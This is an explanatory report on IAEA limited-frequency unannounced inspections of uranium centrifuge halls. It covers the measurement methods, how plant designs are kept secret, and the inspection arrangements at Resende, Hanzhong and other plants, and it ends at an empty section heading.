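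An inspector on the roof would see almost nothing of the centrifuges and so could prove less. The gamma rays from uranium-235 are easily absorbed, so a search for HEU would have to rely mainly on neutrons. The decay products of uranium-238 emit more penetrating gamma rays, which could reveal a hidden stock of uranium. But these products stay behind when the uranium turns to gas, and they take months to build up again. Rooftop gamma measurements would therefore be better suited to finding old stocks of LEU than fresh HEU, which also contains little uranium-238.

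Ports in the end walls would have let inspectors point detectors and cameras into the building from outside. The Portsmouth design had no such ports, and the paper estimated that each building would need 8 to 48. Five of the ten candidates required changes to the building. Such changes were conceivable at Portsmouth because the government had authorised only the first two process buildings. Operators of existing plants would presumably have been less willing to cut ports into their walls.

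### Trusting an instrument in the operator's hands

Another way to keep inspectors off the floor was to have plant staff carry the inspectors' instruments in while the inspectors waited outside and received the readings. An inspection could then start with hardly any notice, because the operator would not have to prepare for a visitor.

Gordon and colleagues thought it fairly easy to protect the instrument itself. The inspectorate could seal it in a tamper-evident case and encrypt its signals, and the operator would have it only briefly. It was harder to know how the employee had used it. Even an instrument nobody has tampered with will measure the wrong pipe if someone holds it there, and a little shielding around the sensor can make HEU look like something else.

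Gordon and colleagues considered two ways of following the employee. In one, the employee would carry a video camera to places the inspector named, while a clock inside the camera timed the walk between them. In the other, a cart would register coded markers along its path and measure distance by the turns of its wheels. They rejected both because the operator would control the cameras, recorders and measuring equipment, and they could easily imagine how the location or the object being measured could be misrepresented. They accepted fixed cameras, since an inspector knows where a fixed camera is and what it should show.

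A detector for a single pipe or centrifuge is useful only at exactly the right spot, and the paper found no feasible way to prove both where staff had used it and that they had used it properly. For some detectors covering a wider area, knowing the position to within a few metres was enough. Devices that reported their location might provide that precision, so a version of the idea stayed among the ten candidates. However, the paper called operator-carried instruments the most technologically difficult approach and said it might prove impracticable.

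Four of the candidates promised little or no entry in normal use, but according to the paper, all four might still require inspectors to go in at other times to confirm that the strategy's assumptions were true and had stayed true. Inspectors can interpret data from a rooftop array, for instance, only if they know how the machines below are arranged and that nobody has added shielding. Someone also had to go in to check the design information, so low-access schemes could make entry rarer but could not safely rule it out.

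The method had sorted the options without testing them, so all ten remained unproven. Gordon and colleagues stressed that calling a combination relevant implied nothing about how well it would work, and some of their judgements rested on preliminary calculations or very limited experiments. They left the frequency of entry to a later study because it would depend on the reliability of the instruments, the delay before entry and the probability of detection the parties wanted. The table therefore cannot show whether quarterly visits backed by fixed monitors would catch more cheating than monthly visits without them.

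### Why the HSP chose a few human entries

LFUA is closest to the most intrusive of the ten candidates, in which inspectors walk the hall floor with portable instruments. Gordon and colleagues had rated that candidate the most likely both to detect misuse and to disclose important technology. The HSP kept that kind of inspection and capped the number of visits.

Menzel describes the problem as making safeguards effective and credible while protecting sensitive information and keeping the burden on the operator small. The American position before the talks had already combined the first two aims. *Views on International Safeguards at Uranium Enrichment Plant*, a 1980 paper by Menzel, Boright and Brenner, concentrated on the first steps needed for effective IAEA inspection, taking into account the need not to compromise sensitive information. Each of the alternatives did badly on at least one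 of Menzel's three aims.

Schemes that kept inspectors out of the hall were not very effective and probably even less credible. They relied on package monitors that did not exist or on unproven rooftop detectors, and inspectors could not see the pipework. A government with no centrifuges of its own would have had to trust a great deal that it could not check. An inspector who had walked through the hall could at least report that it matched the drawings.

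Six of the ten American candidates, including every one that used the roof, the wall ports or the crane bays, depended on features unique to Portsmouth, so they would also have been hard to apply at the plants of all six states. An inspector with a hand-held detector could work in any hall. That advantage must have mattered a good deal in an agreement covering plants in several countries, but it does not show that human entry was the best method at each plant.

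Frequent entry would have detected more, but weekly visits would have brought more inspectors past the machines, given them more time to count and compare, and made them more likely to arrive when a machine was open for repair. The operator would also have had to prepare for and escort every visit. A cap on visits reduces these problems, but less than proportionally, because an observant visitor may learn much of what there is to see on the first day. Gordon and colleagues expected any strategy that let inspectors inside, however rarely, to require some equipment changes.

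The case for accepting fewer visits depends on the visits being unannounced. An operator who does not know the date must keep the hall in its declared state all year or risk discovery on any day it is not. Gordon and colleagues had already noted that the right frequency would depend partly on how much weight the parties gave this deterrent.

The HSP could also require less of each visit to the halls because inspectors continued to verify the declared uranium outside them, and could spend their time inside mainly looking for signs of HEU. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, a 1987 conference paper, the project recommended a "go/no-go" measurement for this purpose, a radiation test of the gas in the pipes that establishes only whether its enrichment is below 20%. The participants concluded that the two kinds of inspection together met the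 IAEA's objectives effectively and efficiently while minimising the risk to sensitive information.

The people who had negotiated the terms reached that verdict less than two years after the American paper had described the effectiveness of its strategies as unproven. The technical work gave good reasons for rejecting a scheme with no entry at all, but much weaker grounds for choosing a particular number of entries. This left more room for the political compromise that the Belfer Center notice describes. Fixed monitors might have allowed still fewer visits, but in 1981 they needed development, and inspectorates had no experience of verifying them remotely. The 1983 approach instead relied heavily on the operator not knowing when the next inspector would arrive.

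## Carrying out an entry

### The 1983 terms

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes what the HSP participants expected at plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes SWU a year. On average, inspectors would make 12 to 15 visits a year for work outside the cascade halls and 4 to 12 for work inside. Operators agreed to open the halls within two hours of a request, which inspectors could make during an announced routine inspection or on a random, unannounced visit.

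Inspectors can make an entry during a routine inspection or on a separate trip. If they made every entry during a routine inspection, they would travel to the plant 12 to 15 times a year, and if they made every entry separately, they would travel 16 to 27 times. Combining trips saves money and disturbs the operator less, but it weakens the search for HEU, because an operator with a week's notice could stop production before the inspectors came. Boyer and colleagues similarly assume in their calculations that the operator never runs undeclared uranium during the annual stocktaking, because inspectors are certain to be there. Inspectors on an announced visit might still see pipework that the operator had not had time to put back, but they are much more likely to find production under way if they arrive unannounced. By 2006 the IAEA was making 6 to 10 entries a year outside its scheduled inspections.

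The IAEA safeguards glossary restricts LFUA to plants with a declared enrichment of 5% or less, in states whose agreements follow the INFCIRC/153 model. Under its definition, inspectors in the cascade area may look around, measure radiation, wipe surfaces for particles, take samples of nuclear material, and apply or check seals.

### Whether the number is a limit

"Limited frequency" meant an expected average of 4 to 12 entries a year, or between one a quarter and one a month, rather than a fixed quota. The participants had agreed on this range, and each plant would negotiate within it. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* describes the approach as defined clearly and unambiguously, but that seems too favorable when the frequency can vary by a factor of three.

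That negotiation produces the plant's facility attachment. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) report in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* that the IAEA usually drafts the attachment from models used at existing plants, then negotiates it with the operator and the national authority. The finished document can specify which instruments inspectors will use and how often, what samples they will collect, and where they may put cameras. Menzel, whose published account draws on the HSP's text, writes of "possible" inspection activities. The common terms therefore listed activities to choose from, and both the choice of activities and the frequency of access depend on the plant's design and operation.

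The arrangements for a plant also include an estimate of the inspector-days needed each year. In the IAEA glossary, this estimate is a guideline, and operating conditions or unforeseen events may require departures from it. The model agreement's yearly ceiling on inspector-days remains the firm maximum.

In practice an agreed number probably works as a soft limit. If an attachment provided for twelve entries and inspectors asked for a thirteenth, the state could cite the rule that routine inspections must be as few as effective safeguards permit. The IAEA would then have to justify the extra entry or start the slower procedure for a special inspection. Inspectors are also obliged to make the agreed number of entries, since Boyer and colleagues write of the "required number". An understaffed inspectorate could not skip some and still claim to have applied the approach.

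### Before the hall opens

Some steps of an entry follow common rules, while others depend on the facility attachment, which the parties do not normally publish.

| Step | Common rule or practice | What varies by plant |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Access within two hours | Number of entries in a year |
| Preparation | Completion within the same two hours | What staff cover, lock away or switch off |
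| Escort and route | Escorts from the state, who must not cause delay | The route and the strategic points on it |
| Observation | Comparison of equipment with the declared design | Areas in view |
| Measurement | Radiation test for gas above 20% | Instrument, pipes and time needed |
| Sampling | Swipes and samples of nuclear material | Sampling places, and any access to cascade gas |
| Recording | Protection of commercial secrets | Material that must stay on site |
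| Follow-up | More measurements and checks of records | Extra access to the hall |

An unannounced entry begins when the inspectors arrive at the site, having given the state no notice. The operator then has up to two hours to let them into the hall.

The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it, also contains a two-hour period, but there it is a minimum. Inspectors already at a site must normally give at least two hours' notice before visiting another place there, which protects the state. Under LFUA, two hours is the longest the operator may take to open the hall.

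Preparation is the least documented step. The operator has legitimate reasons to want some time, such as finding escorts, making open equipment safe and covering sensitive parts. The inspectors may also need a briefing on the plant's access rules, and they have to fetch and set up their instruments. Durst and colleagues advise designers to set aside a locked room of about 4 by 4 metres for the IAEA's portable equipment and computers.

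A dishonest operator could use the same two hours to stop feeding the cascade, disconnect an undeclared cylinder and wheel it away, but restoring the connections among hundreds of machines would take much longer. Because of the risk from cylinders, Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras at the stations where operators feed gas in and draw it off. The IAEA could switch these on at the start of an inspection and see whether anyone removed a cylinder before the inspectors got there. The cameras would not cover an improvised withdrawal point inside the hall. Durst and colleagues say operators or national authorities typically refuse video surveillance there.

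Once the hall is ready, the inspectors enter with their escorts. The attachment specifies which strategic points the inspectors can reach, so inspectors at two plants with the same number of entries may see quite different things.

### Comparing the hall with the drawings

To notice a change, an inspector needs to know what the hall looked like before. The IAEA starts building that knowledge during construction. According to Durst and colleagues, its inspectors may visit as often as every month or quarter during this period to compare the plant with the design information the state provided. They re-examine that information at least once a year. The facility attachment governs the initial check inside the cascade area, and a plant that restricts this check also weakens later comparisons.

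According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for designers and operators, inspectors need to follow the network of pipes by eye, including every valve and flange through which someone could feed in or withdraw uranium hexafluoride. This matters most for detecting batch enrichment, since an extra connection may be its only visible sign.

Ordinary design choices can make the inspector's task harder. A plant with many cross-connections is convenient to run, but it gives the inspector more arrangements to consider, most of them legitimate. Where pipes run through closed spaces, the inspector can't follow them by eye. Headers are large pipes that supply or collect gas for many centrifuges at once. The IAEA guide recommends keeping them free of valves in closed spaces and fitting access panels with sensors that alert the IAEA when someone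 opens them.

The IAEA glossary separates the chance of inspecting while evidence is present from the chance of recognising that evidence. Arriving unannounced improves only the first. An inspector in a hall with thousands of similar machines could still easily walk past one added flange.

Practice in a real plant should help inspectors. In August 2024, Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024) set out plans for an IAEA safeguards testing and training base at Capenhurst. It would use a decommissioned enrichment plant, and Urenco expected it to be fully operational in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center* (2024). Inspectors could learn to read pipework there without using one of their entries.

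### Measuring gas through a pipe wall

Header pipes suit the HSP's recommended 20% test because one reading can cover a whole cascade. The inspector must also be able to trace the pipe from the detector back to the cascade, as the IAEA guide notes. Otherwise, a reassuring result might come from the wrong pipe.

Uranium-235 emits 186-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays, so a detector against the pipe can measure how much uranium-235 is in front of it. But enrichment is a proportion, so the inspector also needs to know the total amount of uranium. This is not much of a problem for a full cylinder, because the solid uranium absorbs gamma rays from deeper inside. The gamma rays that reach the detector come only from an outer layer of roughly constant thickness, so the count rises with enrichment. An article in the trade publication NS Energy describes this method, in which inspectors measure the thickness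 of the steel wall with ultrasound and correct for it.

The gas in a header is so thin that it absorbs almost none of the gamma rays it emits. Doubling the pressure therefore doubles the count, just as doubling the enrichment would. *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* (2018) gives two ways to find how much gas is present, either by measuring the pressure or by sending radiation through the pipe and measuring how much gets through.

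Low pressure also makes the signal faint. A pipe 110 mm across, filled with uranium hexafluoride at a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, holds only about one gram of uranium per metre. The detector has to pick out gamma rays from this uranium through the pipe's metal wall, while other pipes and machines nearby also give off radiation.

Deposits inside the pipe are a further difficulty. When air leaks in, uranium hexafluoride reacts with the moisture and leaves solid uranium compounds on the pipe wall. New metal surfaces also acquire a coating when a plant first starts up. In the 110 mm pipe, a layer about half a thousandth of a millimetre thick would hold as much uranium as the gas, and its uranium-235 emits the same gamma rays.

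A uranium deposit inside the pipe can make the measured enrichment too high or too low. Suppose the gas and the deposit are both at 4%, and the deposit holds four times as much uranium as the gas. An inspector who counts gamma rays from both but calculates the amount of uranium from the gas pressure will get an enrichment of 20%, and a compliant plant will fail the test. Including the deposit in the total avoids that error but can hide highly enriched gas. If gas at 90% flows past an old 4% deposit containing five times as much uranium, the average is about 18%, and the pipe passes the test.

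The HSP had at least made the task easier by asking only for a go/no-go result. Ordinary reactor fuel is so far below the 20% threshold that even a fairly inaccurate instrument can tell the difference. A yes-or-no answer also reveals little about how the plant is running. But gas at 15% would pass, even though that is at least three times the enrichment the plant has declared. The IAEA glossary lists production above the declared level among the things LFUA should help to detect, and this test covers only part of that range.

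*Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology* (Swindle, 1985) describes an American technique that tested whether the gas in a header was enriched above 20%, and whether gas above 20% had been there in the previous 24 hours. The second test is a good answer to the access delay, because an operator who stopped making HEU when the inspectors arrived, and pumped out the pipe before they reached it, could still fail. The evidence probably came from thorium-231, the decay product of uranium-235, which stays on the pipe wall when the uranium gas moves on and has a half-life close to 24 hours. A portable analyser guided the inspector through the steps and applied the decision rule automatically.

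American and British researchers had meanwhile been comparing their methods. Close, Strittmatter and colleagues (1985), in *Measurement of the Enrichment of Uranium in the Pipework*, called the results from working commercial plants "very encouraging" and expected a complete measurement, including setup, to take about 30 minutes on pipes around 110 mm across. At that rate, measuring one pipe in each of the 48 cascades in a building of the Portsmouth design would have taken 24 hours. An inspector-day in the model agreement is at most eight hours, enough for 16 pipes if the inspector did nothing else. Inspectors would have had to choose a sample of headers, preferably at random.

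Operators were more cautious. *The development and experience of safeguards* reports that in 1987 the operators at Almelo and Gronau would welcome any method that was quick and reliably confirmed LEU. Even one false report of HEU could be very damaging for a company selling reactor fuel. For its accounting checks, the IAEA typically sets the chance of a false alarm at around 1%. If the same rate applied to headers, an inspector who measured eight of them on each of twelve entries a year would wrongly report HEU about once a year.

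The two assessments can be reconciled. Close and colleagues acknowledged that some features of their technique were specific to each plant, and their half-hour was an expectation rather than a time recorded in routine inspections. A method that worked well on one set of pipes could still fail to satisfy an operator whose pipes were narrower or more heavily coated. Until that changed, the early entries presumably relied heavily on what inspectors could see.

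### Monitors on the header pipes

The IAEA later approved two instruments for routine measurements on headers. Inspectors bring the portable cascade header enrichment monitor (CHEM) with them. The continuous enrichment monitor (CEMO) is fixed in place and keeps measuring after they leave.

*IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes one use of CHEM. The United States was blending surplus HEU down to LEU at the plant, and the IAEA wanted to verify this. CHEM measured the enrichment in a pipe about 20 cm across that carried HEU and in one about 8 cm across that carried the LEU product. The test was a useful demonstration on real process gas, but the inspectors already knew what each pipe should contain. Finding undeclared HEU in a centrifuge hall is harder because inspectors also have to choose the right pipe and be there at the right time.

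When CEMO is attached to a header pipe, an operator cannot wait for the inspectors to leave and then send HEU through that pipe without the monitor registering it. However, it gives no information about gas that leaves through another pipe. Someone still has to check that the declared route is the real one and that nobody has interfered with the instrument. In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) therefore proposed combining unattended monitors with four to seven unannounced inspections a year, during which inspectors could collect samples and check or service the equipment.

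Adoption was slow. In 2009 Durst and colleagues described field use of CEMO as limited but thought wider use of fixed go/no-go monitors was likely. Ten years later, the IAEA guide reported that Capenhurst had removed its CEMO and was waiting for a replacement technology. Some approved instruments do not suit every plant, for example because they need a pipe of a minimum diameter. More than three decades after the HSP asked for a simple test, the IAEA was still supporting research to improve or replace both monitors.

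At some plants inspectors can avoid the problem of the pipe wall by taking gas directly from the cascade for analysis. This gives a proper measurement of the isotopes, but it requires a sampling point and the operator's cooperation, and the inspectors must be sure which cascade the gas came from.

### What a swipe can show

In 1993 the IAEA began overhauling safeguards, after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material was under inspection. The IAEA called the overhaul Programme 93+2 because it planned to finish within two years. According to Boyer and colleagues, one outcome was environmental sampling inside and outside cascade halls as another way to detect HEU production.

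An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth from an authorised kit, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, with a record of everyone who handles it. Analysts there can pick out single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They hit each particle with a beam of ions and use a mass spectrometer to measure the isotopes in the fragments.

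The particles come from small releases of uranium hexafluoride, which turns into solid dust on contact with moist air. A centrifuge plant runs below atmospheric pressure, so a leak usually draws air in. But some gas can escape when staff disconnect a cylinder or open equipment for repair, and an operator making HEU would have to connect and disconnect some container to remove the HEU.

Particle analysis deals with several weaknesses of the header test. A gamma detector averages over everything in front of it, whereas the laboratory measures particles one at a time, so a few enriched to 60% would stand out among many at 4%. Particle analysis can also reveal uranium enriched to 15%, which a go/no-go instrument would pass.

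The larger change was that the evidence lasts longer. If an operator made HEU for a week and then restored the hall, the header instrument that Swindle described could detect this only during that week and for about a day afterwards. Dust can remain on surfaces for much longer, and an operator could not easily be sure of removing every particle from a large hall. An inspector who came two months later would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding some. Even an entry on an announced visit became more useful, because an operator with a week's notice can stop production but may not have time to clean up.

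Inspectors cannot tell from a swipe how much HEU the plant made, and a swipe is a poor guide to when the plant made it. A particle may also have an innocent origin, such as a used cylinder or second-hand equipment from a site that once handled HEU. A positive result is a strong reason to ask questions, but does not by itself prove that the cascade made HEU.

Environmental sampling is also slow. NS Energy describes it as very accurate but less timely and less cost-effective than measurements on the spot. Transport, queues and laboratory work mean that results usually take weeks or months, which can exceed the one-month timeliness goal for HEU. An operator who expected to finish a weapon quickly might accept being found out later. Boyer and colleagues thought in 2010 that environmental sampling would deter misuse if it were "completely effective and timely", but timeliness is difficult to achieve.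 A header measurement is much less sensitive, but the inspector has the result before leaving the hall.

Swipes also made inspectors less dependent on entering the hall. HEU withdrawn through the normal stations may leave particles there, which inspectors can collect on any visit. NS Energy reports that inspectors take swipes in process areas generally, but only occasionally inside the halls. A swipe from the hall matters most if the operator has withdrawn HEU through an improvised connection near the machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* (2017) still lists hall entries, short-notice inspections and swipes as checks against undeclared HEU production.

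### Records, and results that look wrong

Inspectors need a record that others can check later. For each sample, they need to write down where, when and how they took it, and keep control of it until it reaches the laboratory. The laboratory may keep part of a sample in case someone disputes the result.

Recording what the hall looks like is more awkward. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA typically keeps sensitive photographs and drawings at the plant, in a secure enclosure sealed jointly with the national authorities. An inspector who sees an unfamiliar pipe may therefore have no picture to show colleagues in Vienna, and can compare the pipe with the drawings only at the plant.

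The IAEA uses the term "discrepancy" for an inconsistency between measurements, records, reports or other safeguards evidence, and its guide gives additional measurements and a review of records as examples of follow-up. When a header fails the 20% test, the sensible course is to repeat the measurement, look for a deposit, trace the pipe again and, where the plant has a sampling point, take a gas sample. These steps should resolve most alarms, because a deposit can easily distort the detector's reading.

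Published guidance is more specific about uranium that is unaccounted for. Durst and colleagues explain that if the unaccounted-for amount approaches 75 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA may ask to verify cylinders again and measure uranium left in the cascade halls. If the amount stays at or above 75 kg, the IAEA may declare an anomaly and could report it to its Board of Governors and in its annual safeguards report. An accounting problem can therefore lead to extra measurements inside the cascade halls even when nobody suspects HEU production.

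A refusal to open the hall would be more serious. An accident or a safety alarm could explain a delay beyond two hours, but the operator could also be hiding something. If the state's explanations were inadequate, the IAEA could begin the procedure for a special inspection. The model agreement allows the Board to call on the state to act without delay where action is essential and urgent. The inspectors have no power to force the door, and an operator could remove much of the visible evidence while officials were talking. The inspectors would then have to rely on altered pipework, particles and whatever they had already measured.

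## Keeping the design secret

An inspection of a cascade hall should establish whether the plant makes highly enriched uranium, while revealing as little as possible about how its centrifuges work. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009), a survey from the Oak Ridge laboratory, lists both aims among the objectives of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP). The aims conflict because almost anything that helps an inspector see more of the pipework also shows more of the plant.

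### What a visitor could learn

The casing hides the most valuable secrets, which are the design of the rotor and its bearings and how the manufacturer makes them. Operators also protect the output of each machine, the layout of the cascade, and operating data such as pressures, flow rates and how often machines break down.

A visitor can still pick up clues. The height of a casing limits how long the rotor can be, the pipework shows how the designers arranged the steps of the cascade, and the number of disconnected machines gives some idea of the failure rate. The sound of the hall may hint at how fast the rotors turn. Enrichment readings at several points would show how much each step enriches the uranium. Most of these clues are of little use alone, but a competitor could combine them.

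How much a visitor learns depends on what the visitor already knows. A government with no centrifuges would gain little from a glimpse of the hall, because it still could not make a rotor, but an experienced designer would gain more. This is awkward for the inspectorate, because the inspector most likely to recognise a misplaced pipe is also the one best able to interpret everything else in view.

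Measurements can reveal more than their purpose requires. Australia ended its centrifuge research in 1983 and later let the IAEA test environmental sampling in the buildings it had used. According to Laughter, staff had cleaned, decontaminated and repeatedly repainted the buildings over about ten years. The IAEA could still tell where the different parts of the work had been done, and what average and maximum enrichment the researchers had reached. This is strong evidence that swipe samples can detect cheating, but the samples also revealed how well the research programme had performed. Australia was more protective of the machines themselves, refusing the IAEA access to the dismantled components on commercial grounds and allowing limited access only during the reforms of the 1990s.

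### What each protection costs the inspector

The simplest way to protect the design is to let inspectors in less often, but this gives them fewer chances to arrive while there is something to find. A subtler compromise is to delay their access. Laughter explains that two hours was considered long enough for an operator to protect proprietary information but too short to remove all evidence of illicit activity, though this may not be equally true at every plant.

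Escorts restrict inspectors little, but the escorts see which pipes are examined, and a dishonest operator could use that knowledge before the next visit. Agreed routes restrict inspectors more. The IAEA guide for designers divides activities in the hall into those the inspector performs, those the inspector may watch and those the operator should conceal. It suggests a well-defined route from which inspectors can see the necessary piping but not the proprietary equipment. However, a fixed route also shows the operator where the inspector will not go. The hall design recommended in the guide reduces this problem by having few openings where pipes enter or leave, sampling points within the inspectors' reach, and no clutter along the route. This is fairly easy to do in a new building, but changing an existing one can be difficult and expensive.

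The guide treats curtains and covers as a last resort, for cases where keeping inspectors away from a location would not adequately protect the secret. One likely reason is that inspectors can check every pipe that crosses the boundary of a closed area, but a cover in the middle of the hall may hide a connection they need to see. They also cannot tell whether the equipment under the cover is the same each time.

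Operators can also limit what an instrument reports. At Capenhurst, the British at first allowed the portable header monitor only at a place they chose outside the cascade hall, and only to give a yes-or-no result. The fixed monitors installed later sent IAEA headquarters in Vienna a daily message indicating whether the equipment was working and whether enrichment was within the declared range. Such a message reveals very little about the plant, but if it indicates a problem, the IAEA has to send someone to find out why.

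Limits on time can be just as restrictive. Laughter reports that the IAEA had difficulty using the portable monitor at Gronau because of low gas pressure, heavy deposits, narrow pipes and the short time available for measurement during an entry. A longer measurement would have helped with the faint signal but kept the inspectors among the machines for longer.

Specialists in Vienna cannot consult sensitive drawings that are kept at the plant. The store has joint seals, however, so neither side can open it without the other noticing. This keeps the drawings secret and lets the inspectors trust that nobody has replaced them.

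The state's right to object to an inspector most directly addresses the problem of the expert visitor. Britain's current safeguards agreement, the *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (UK Government, 2024), allows the government to object when the IAEA proposes an inspector or at any later time. The IAEA must then propose someone else, and the article does not require the government to give a reason. A technology holder can use this right to keep out a person with ties to a rival, which may be what the staff at Almelo wanted when they turned inspectors away.

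A government can also withdraw approval from inspectors to get rid of those who understand its plants best. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) lists Iran's withdrawal of approval among its acts of retribution against the IAEA. Iran still had 122 approved inspectors in September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), but that figure does not show how many of them knew enough to interpret what they saw in a cascade.

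### What inspectors may do with what they know

All these measures limit what inspectors see, but the operator depends on the IAEA's confidentiality rules to protect what they do see. The British agreement forbids the IAEA to publish information it obtains through inspection or pass it to any state, organisation or person, except for specific information that its Board or particular staff members need for safeguards work. The IAEA needs a Board decision and Britain's consent to publish even summaries of the nuclear material under inspection.

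The exception for the Board allows disclosure to government representatives, and some of those governments own or host enrichment companies. An operator therefore has to trust the IAEA to tell the Board only what it needs to know, and the representatives to keep that information confidential.

The IAEA's Statute also forbids individual staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work, and the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to have procedures for breaches of confidentiality. The IAEA can discipline or dismiss an employee who breaks the rules. Prosecuting inspectors is harder because they have immunity for official acts unless the Director General waives it.

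These penalties are light compared with the possible loss. Dismissal would not deter someone whom a rival company or a government had paid well enough. The British agreement requires claims between Britain and the IAEA for damage caused by safeguards to be settled under international law. It sets no scale of compensation and gives the plant's operator no claim of its own, so the operator would have to persuade its government to act. Compensation would not make the design secret again, so operators have a strong interest in controlling what inspectors see.

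### The dispute at Resende

Brazil, which had not taken part in the HSP, tested how far an operator could take that control. In early 2004, its state nuclear company was preparing to open a centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, using machines designed by the Brazilian navy. IAEA inspectors who visited found parts of the plant and its equipment concealed. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, Brazil offered to allow tests on uranium entering and leaving the plant and on the surrounding area. This was close to the boundary inspection that Los Alamos had found inadequate in the 1970s.

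Brazil said that its machines were up to 30% more efficient than anything previously possible. *Brazil as Litmus Test* (Squassoni and Fite, 2005) traces the claim to a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough to shield the sensitive parts before each entry, a problem that permanent screens would have removed. IAEA spokesperson Melissa Fleming said that the agency needed visual access to the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could misuse the plant. The request matched the agency's practice elsewhere.

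Brazil and the IAEA both compromised in the autumn of 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* reports that on 19 October Brazil showed visiting inspectors the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels about two metres high. Brazil had proposed lowering the panels slightly to expose the pipes. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission said that the IAEA was no longer asking for total and unrestricted access. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that on 25 November the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle, which he expected to allow credible inspections while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets.

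Squassoni and Fite give the apparent terms. Brazil could cover the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades. For later modules it had to redesign the casings, presumably so that the casings themselves would hide the bearings. In return, the IAEA got additional seals, cameras or similar measures at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the approach was adequate.

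Critics objected to the exception as much as to the screens. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, and said that Brazil's restrictions had raised concerns about its commitment to the treaty. The timing was also bad, because Iran's secret centrifuge programme had only recently come to light. Brazil had run its own secret military programme until about 1990. There were persistent rumours that it had covertly acquired its centrifuge design from Germany or Pakistan, in which case the screens would have been hiding the technology's origin. Some specialists also doubted the commercial argument, saying that Urenco had tried a similar bearing arrangement and dropped it as inefficient.

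Brazil's defenders pointed to its record and to its rights under the safeguards agreements. In a note that Agência Brasil (2004) published in April, the foreign ministry said that Brazil was imposing no condition that would prevent effective safeguards, and that ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants, had already accepted Brazil's proposed procedures. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said publicly that Brazil had no interest in a nuclear weapon. Squassoni and Fite took the critics' concerns seriously, but by 2005 they too had found no evidence for doubting Brazil's basic commitment to remaining free of nuclear weapons.

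The settlement looks reasonable as a way of detecting HEU. An inspector looking for a re-piped cascade or an extra withdrawal point needs to see pipes and valves, which Brazil eventually showed. Seeing the bearings would have added little. But the screens also made it harder to judge how much enrichment the machines could do. Critics of the HSP approach, whom Squassoni and Fite cite, had already complained that the IAEA does not verify the capacity of individual centrifuges, so an operator could understate it and use the surplus to make unrecorded LEU. Laughter gives Resende's planned capacity as 120,000 SWU a year. If a plant declared that figure and its machines did 30% more, the hidden 36,000 SWU would be enough to make the LEU starting material for about eight bombs a year. Brazil is unlikely to have understated its capacity, since it advertised its machines' efficiency, but the calculation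 shows why inspectors would find it hard to accept secrecy about performance.

Routine work has continued under the arrangement. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records joint inspections with the IAEA in the two countries, including unannounced ones. In 2025, ABACC also held a course for both agencies' inspectors on the procedures at Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, 2025).

### Different terms at different plants

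The inspection approach at Hanzhong, like the one at Resende, departed from the 1983 model. China bought centrifuge plants from Russia in the 1990s, and neither country had taken part in the HSP. The IAEA, China and Russia studied how to inspect plants of this type and adopted an approach for those at Hanzhong that left out unannounced entries.

Laughter's explanation for this is mainly practical. China's size and the plant's location would have made unannounced inspections ineffective, probably because inspectors could hardly travel there without the authorities knowing. The Russian design also used steel pipes, which made the fixed header monitors less effective, and its flexible piping would have let an operator route gas around them. The inspectors instead relied on routine visits, material accounting, a modified form of environmental sampling and a balance of separative work. The last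 of these compares the enrichment work implied by the plant's declared uranium with its design capacity. The result is only as reliable as the capacity figure, so this check has the same weakness as inspection at Resende.

Even among the HSP states, operators accepted different combinations of measures. The table shows the arrangements in 2009, except for Resende, where it shows the settlement reached in 2004.

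| Plant | What inspectors could use |
|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | Walks through the halls and swipes; reportedly no continuous enrichment monitor |
| Gronau, Germany | All the HSP measures and swipes; no continuous enrichment monitor |
| Capenhurst, United Kingdom | All the HSP measures and swipes, continuous monitors on product pipes, and cameras in places out of sight during an entry |
| Rokkasho, Japan | All the HSP measures, and swipes inside the halls |
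| Resende, Brazil | A view of pipes and valves with the bearings covered, and extra measures where gas enters and leaves |
| Hanzhong, China | Routine visits, accounting, modified swipes and a balance of separative work |

At Capenhurst, cameras covered areas that inspectors could not see during an entry. The operator accepted this extra monitoring, despite the usual objection to cameras, in exchange for keeping people out of those areas.

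As with the American and British plants, the Chinese exception is mainly a problem of equal treatment, because China already has nuclear weapons. In 2009, only the Hanzhong plants were under IAEA inspection. Zhang (2025), in *China's Uranium Enrichment*, counts three large civilian centrifuge sites, at Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan. A European or Japanese operator could fairly complain that a growing competitor had exposed much less of its industry to inspectors.

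### Whether the protection worked

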